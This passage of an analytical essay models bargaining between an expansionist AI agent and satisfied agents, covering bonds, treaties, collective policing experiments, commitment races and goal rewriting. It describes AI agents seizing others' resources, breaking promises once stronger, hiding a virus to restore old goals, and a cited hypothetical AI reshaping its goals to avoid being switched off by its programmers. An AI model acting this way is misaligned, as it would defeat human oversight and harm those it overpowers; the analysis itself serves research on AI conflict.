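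An expansionist that values every unit equally has no such fear of losing. An even chance of winning the race is worth 5,000.5 units to it, so it would turn down an even split of 5,000. But a satisfied agent that needs only 10 units can offer it the other 9,990, which the expansionist should prefer to the race unless it is at least 99.9 per cent sure of winning. A deal is therefore easy to agree on, even late in the race.

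After winning, the expansionist could gain 10 units by breaking its word, so a bond of slightly more than 10 would deter it. That is about a thousandth of what it would own by then, but more than everything it has when it signs, so it couldn't post the bond then. Discussing private deals over future income, Forethought makes the general point that escrow can't hold wealth that nobody has yet. The expansionist could promise to add to the bond as it grew, but it would have to keep that promise when it was stronger.

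Forethought's first suggestion for enforcing a deal without a higher authority is balanced growth. The parties would expand in proportion and retaliate against small violations. This needs three conditions:

1. Each side can observe the other's resources and abilities.
2. No single violation can be decisive.
3. Both sides care enough about future cooperation to give up a quick gain.

The Soviet–American treaties on nuclear arms relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. One of those treaties limited missile defences, so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation. But Forethought worries that a country might secretly develop the technology to break away.

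Balanced growth suits two great powers better than it suits an expansionist and a satisfied agent. The second condition would eventually fail once the satisfied agent stopped growing.

The parties could also sign a shorter deal and renegotiate it later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign when nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. Forethought warns that the new terms would reflect each side's power at the time, and that both might race to improve their positions as the deadline approached. A satisfied agent might gain little from a 20-year guarantee if the expansionist could take its holdings in year 21.

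Forethought is on balance hopeful that some mixture of these methods could enforce a deal between great powers. The methods can support one another. For instance, if a satisfied agent's machines were worth little to anyone else, a smaller bond would be enough, and a weaker enforcer could guard it.

### How AI agents differ from states

Rulers once exchanged relatives as hostages, and this worked because a ruler couldn't replace a son or daughter. An expansionist could hand over a complete copy of itself and lose nothing if the holder destroyed it. Its bond would have to be something hard to copy, such as hardware, energy or land. An enemy can also find and recapture these more easily than a secret or a reputation.

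Treaties between states have also benefited because military power changes slowly. A navy takes years to build and train, which gives other countries time to notice a violation and respond. An AI agent that already had enough hardware could copy a new attack program onto all its machines in hours. Limits on physical equipment look more promising than limits on software, because chip factories and power stations still take years to build.

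In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability created by nuclear weapons. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country could make conquest ruinous even if it fell far behind in AI. A satisfied AI agent with a comparable weapon wouldn't need a custodian to hold collateral, because it could threaten the expansionist's cities or data centres directly. But it would have to keep that weapon hidden and working while the expansionist got better at finding it.

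## Would a credible promise end the case for collective policing?

If one of these methods works, a satisfied agent can be certain that the expansionist will never touch its holdings. An agent that cares only about its own holdings then has no reason to risk them in a fight over another agent's. By this argument, every such agent with a credible guarantee should leave the coalition, and collective policing should collapse once enough of them do.

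### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

The same problem arises between a ruler and his subjects. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects their rights if he expects them to resist together, but he may be able to violate one group's rights and share the proceeds with another group so that it does not resist. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turns Weingast's model into a game with specific payoffs.

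The ruler faces two groups, A and B. If he wrongs a group, it loses 6 units, but he gains only 3 because the seizure destroys the rest. If he wrongs only A, he gives 1 of his 3 units to B. A group that resists gives up 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

| What the ruler does | Who resists | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongs nobody | Nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrongs A and pays B | Nobody | 8 | 2 | 9 |
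| Wrongs A and pays B | Only A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrongs A and pays B | Both | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrongs both | Nobody | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrongs both | Both | 0 | 7 | 7 |

When the ruler wrongs A, B gets 9 if it does nothing and 7 if it joins A in resisting. So B does nothing, and A won't resist alone. If they play only once, there are three equilibria: the ruler wrongs A, he wrongs B, or he wrongs both because each group expects the other to do nothing. He never respects both groups' rights, although that would give the three players the largest total payoff.

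Repeating the game can change this. Suppose both groups resist every wrong, but if either ever stands by, resistance ends and the ruler wrongs both from then on. If he wrongs A, B can stand by and get 9 now and 2 in each later period, or resist and get 7 now and 8 in each later period. By resisting, B gives up 2 now to gain 6 in each later period, which is worthwhile if its discount factor is above 1/4.

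A credible guarantee undoes this result, because B resists only out of fear of what the ruler will do to it later. Weingast's model has no such guarantee, but its payoffs imply that an expansionist bound to spare B wouldn't even need to pay B to stand by. B would get 8 in every period by standing by, or 7 now and 8 afterwards by resisting, so it would stand by no matter how patient it was.

One of Weingast's cases is England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II moved against the Whigs with the Tories' support. When his brother James II turned on the Tories too, leaders of both parties joined to remove him. The Tories would have had less reason to join if James could have made them a credible promise.

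Collective policing is hard to sustain even without a credible promise to spare some agents. Cason and Mui had students play the game in groups that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each period, which should be more than high enough to sustain policing. After the first 20 periods, the players in the ruler's role still wronged someone 88 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when players changed groups every period.

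### The offer depends on the threat

The expansionist makes its offer because other agents could still stop it. In the earlier worked example, it gained far more from a deal with a satisfied agent that had allies than from a deal with one that had none. If the allies disband as soon as it announces a guarantee, it has little reason to finish making the guarantee binding. An expansionist with 40 units that grew by 10 per cent a year would match its three neighbours' combined 60 units in a little over four years, so it could win by prolonging the negotiations.

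The coalition should therefore stay together until the guarantee binds. After that, a satisfied agent no longer needs bargaining power over this expansionist, but it may need some over the next one. The first expansionist has promised only to leave the agent's holdings alone, not to defend them, and a second has no reason to make concessions to anyone if the coalition has dissolved.

Some guarantees also bind only while their recipients can enforce them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler who has defeated his rivals is tempted to ignore the supporters who helped him, so they need a court or council where they can judge him collectively. A guarantee that worked this way would still require a narrower form of policing. Its recipients would have to punish any breach against one of their own, though they could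 ignore thefts against outsiders.

### Satisfied agents can bind themselves too

Whatever makes the guarantee credible could also make a mutual-defence pact credible. In Cason and Mui's game, A and B could each commit to resist any seizure from either of them, provided the other made the same commitment. The expansionist would then get 0 by seizing and 6 by holding back, so it would hold back and nobody would have to fight. B would get 8, the same as under the guarantee.

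The pact may also be easier to make credible than the expansionist's promise. An ally that deserts saves 1 unit, while an expansionist that seizes A's holdings and pays nobody gains 3, so a smaller bond would be enough to keep the ally from deserting. The balance of power also doesn't shift among satisfied agents that are similar in size and aren't growing.

Although binding commitments stop allies from deserting, agents can still choose not to join. Suppose ten satisfied agents hold 6 units each and face an expansionist with 40. Seven of them together hold 42, enough to outweigh it, so up to three could stay out and still be protected. The members could prevent this by defending only one another, which would leave outsiders to rely on the expansionist's promise.

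Joining first can be dangerous. In the experiment, players in the ruler's role targeted those who had resisted on someone else's behalf. In one set of eight-period games, there were nine cases in which the ruler began by wronging one player and only the spared player resisted. In eight of them, the ruler made the spared player the next victim. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted, spared players resisted more often. Satisfied agents might therefore negotiate their pact in secret and publish it only once everyone has signed.

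Even non-binding messages helped. When players could privately tell each other what they intended, the share of periods in which the ruler wronged someone fell from 88 to 53 per cent in the games of uncertain length. The spared player's message mattered most. When only the victim signalled an intention to resist, both players resisted less than 4 per cent of the time. When the spared player signalled it too, that rose to between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

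The pact's main weakness is that it lasts only while its members are strong enough to enforce it. If they punish theft but allow growth, the expansionist can grow until it is stronger than all of them combined without breaking their rules. The guarantee is supposed to protect them after that point. They could also limit the expansionist's growth, which would be balancing, or use the pact to insist on a binding guarantee while they still can.

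### Who gets left out?

If the expansionist bound itself to spare every agent, it would give up seizure, and collective policing would have nothing to punish. But it would rather spare only as many agents as it must. In the game, it gets 6 by sparing everyone and 9 by sparing only B.

An agent that cares only about its own holdings has no reason to fight for an agent the guarantee leaves out. But the excluded agent, A, has a strong reason to keep the satisfied agent, B, in the coalition. Resisting uses up 1 of B's units, and A could promise to replace it. B has no use for extra units, but it does need to replace those it loses in a fight. B would then have 8 units whether it resisted or stood by, so the slightest doubt about the guarantee would tip it towards resisting. A would have 6 left, compared with 2 if it lost its holdings.

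The agents could also refuse any guarantee that doesn't cover all of them. They would agree to this most easily before they knew whom the expansionist meant to spare. If A and B are equally likely to be the victim, each would average 5 units without a pact and 8 with one, so both should sign. Once the expansionist has credibly promised to spare B, only A still needs the pact.

### What if a satisfied agent cares about more than its holdings?

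So far B has given no weight to what happens to A. Suppose B values each of A's units at a fraction *w* of one of its own. Joining A in a single successful act of resistance takes 1 unit from B and saves 5 for A, so B should join if *w* is above one-fifth. If that act also restrains the expansionist for good, and the discount factor is 0.9, it saves A the equivalent of 59 units. B should then join if *w* is above 1/59, which is about 1.7 per cent.

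People do show some concern of this kind. When players changed groups every period, a spared player had nothing to gain by helping the victim. But when players could exchange messages, the spared player still signalled resistance in 306 of 890 cases. When both players signalled resistance, both then resisted about half the time. These players were students playing for modest sums, and an AI agent might have no such concern.

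Caring may not be enough to make an agent help if it can't tell whether others care too. Cason and Mui show that a spared player who wants the ruler to fail may still not act, because the ruler could target it next and the player it helped might not help in return. The guarantee makes this worse, because B would lose its protection by defending A.

A satisfied agent's needs may also change. Suppose it holds the 20 units it needs today but might one day need 25. While many agents own resources, it can buy the extra 5 from whichever offers the best terms. Once the expansionist has absorbed the others, the expansionist is the only seller, and a guarantee covering the original 20 units doesn't oblige it to sell more. The satisfied agent therefore has a reason to protect other owners even if it never doubts the guarantee.

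### Who binds first?

Each side would like to commit first. If A and B have visibly bound themselves to resist, the expansionist does best to leave both alone. If the expansionist has visibly bound itself to seize A's holdings whatever happens, B does best not to intervene. But if each side commits before it can see what the other has done, they fight.

| Commitment that comes first | Expansionist | A | B |
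|---|---|---|---|
| The mutual-defence pact | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The plan to seize A's holdings and spare B | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Both, before either side sees the other's | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A clash hurts the expansionist most in this game because resisters give up little and are certain to succeed, but in the four-agent world the allies might lose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar clash in its research agenda on AI conflict. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. Each could promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible, but the other might exploit this by demanding more. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that its opponent would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Such a program would demand everything from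 a satisfied agent whose code showed that it would always avoid a fight.

One proposed remedy is a *safe Pareto improvement*, such as the renegotiation step that lets two programs replace a fight with an outcome better for both. For example, two AIs might disagree about what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They could keep these demands but agree in advance that, if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using such a device. More ambitiously, they could simulate the war and honour the result.

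Replacing a real war with a simulated one may do little for a satisfied agent. Suppose a real war in the four-agent world would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and the expansionist would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. Simulating the war would save those 20 units and raise the expansionist's expected holdings from 24 to 30. But the three satisfied agents would need only 60 units between them, so the 80 left after winning a real war would already be enough. In a simulated war, they would still have a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, and if they lost, they would have to hand over their holdings without a fight.

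The agents might also demand more once they expected conflict to do less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that each agent may want proof that the others are demanding no more than they would have if it had refused to take part. Hasty commitments could also rule out any such reduction in damage.

### Changing goals instead of promising restraint

The expansionist could go further and stop wanting what it has promised not to take. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips. It considers promising its programmers to look after their welfare, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they would probably know this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what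 the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

Much later, the AI meets alien superintelligences that form coalitions and fight wars over the universe's resources. Each has to persuade its partners it won't betray them. Competition becomes so intense that the AI keeps giving up parts of its original goal to influence the others, until paperclips are only a small percentage of what it cares about.

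Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants. An agent far stronger than all the others doesn't need to worry about how they treat it, so it would keep its original goals. The satisfied agents would therefore have to demand the change while together they could still threaten the expansionist.

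If the change were genuine, it would have a large advantage over a promise. An expansionist that had only promised restraint would still want the holdings and look for gaps in the wording. One that wanted the satisfied agents to keep what they needed would try to close those gaps and have reason to give its successors the same goal.

A smaller change would be easier for the expansionist to accept. It could add to its goals a penalty of 1.1 units for every unit it took from a protected agent, so that taking a unit always left it worse off. It would remain just as eager to take from everyone else. But a penalty on *taking* has the same gaps as a promise not to take.

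Other agents would also have to verify that the change was real and would last. The expansionist might hide a virus that later restored its old goals. Miller and colleagues point out that the changed AI would not want to revert, so it would search itself for such a virus. The search would use resources and might not fully reassure the other agents.

An agent can also give up its new goals in a later deal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that become allies by giving equal weight to both products. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. An expansionist could trade away its concern for satisfied agents in the same way. Satisfied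 agents should therefore ask for a further clause that makes the expansionist refuse any later change that would weaken their protection.

The ability to rewrite goals also makes a good reputation less valuable. An agent that has betrayed someone can regain trust by visibly making itself honest, so it has less to lose by cheating. But if everyone knows that the expansionist could make itself trustworthy this way, a satisfied agent should be suspicious when the expansionist offers only a promise.

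### Which agents would leave the coalition?

An agent's choice depends on how reliable the guarantee is and how likely the coalition is to win. Suppose the expansionist moves against A, and B must decide whether to resist with A or accept a guarantee. Let *s* be the chance that joint resistance succeeds and *q* the chance that the guarantee holds. If resistance succeeds, the expansionist is restrained permanently. If it fails, both agents lose their holdings. If B accepts the guarantee and the expansionist breaks it, B loses its holdings in the next period.

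With a discount factor of 0.9, resisting is worth 19 + 60*s* to B and standing by is worth 26 + 54*q*. B therefore does better to leave the coalition if

$$q>\frac{60s-7}{54}$$

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Reliability needed if B cares only about itself | Reliability needed if B gives A's units a tenth of the weight of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | No guarantee is enough |
| 70% | 65% | 72% |
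| 50% | 43% | 48% |
| 30% | 20% | 24% |

These thresholds differ from those in the earlier worked example because the games have different payoffs, but they also rise with the coalition's strength. A binding pact raises *s*, while the expansionist's growth and each departure from the coalition lower it.

The first agents to leave the coalition would be those that had a guarantee, cared only about their own holdings, expected their needs to stay the same and doubted that their allies would fight. Agents without a guarantee would stay, and so would those that might later need other owners to trade with, if they thought policing could work. If the guarantee were perfect, an agent that cared only about its present holdings would leave even a coalition that was certain to win. An agent that valued A's units a tenth as much as its own would stay only if the coalition's chance of success were above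 93 per cent.
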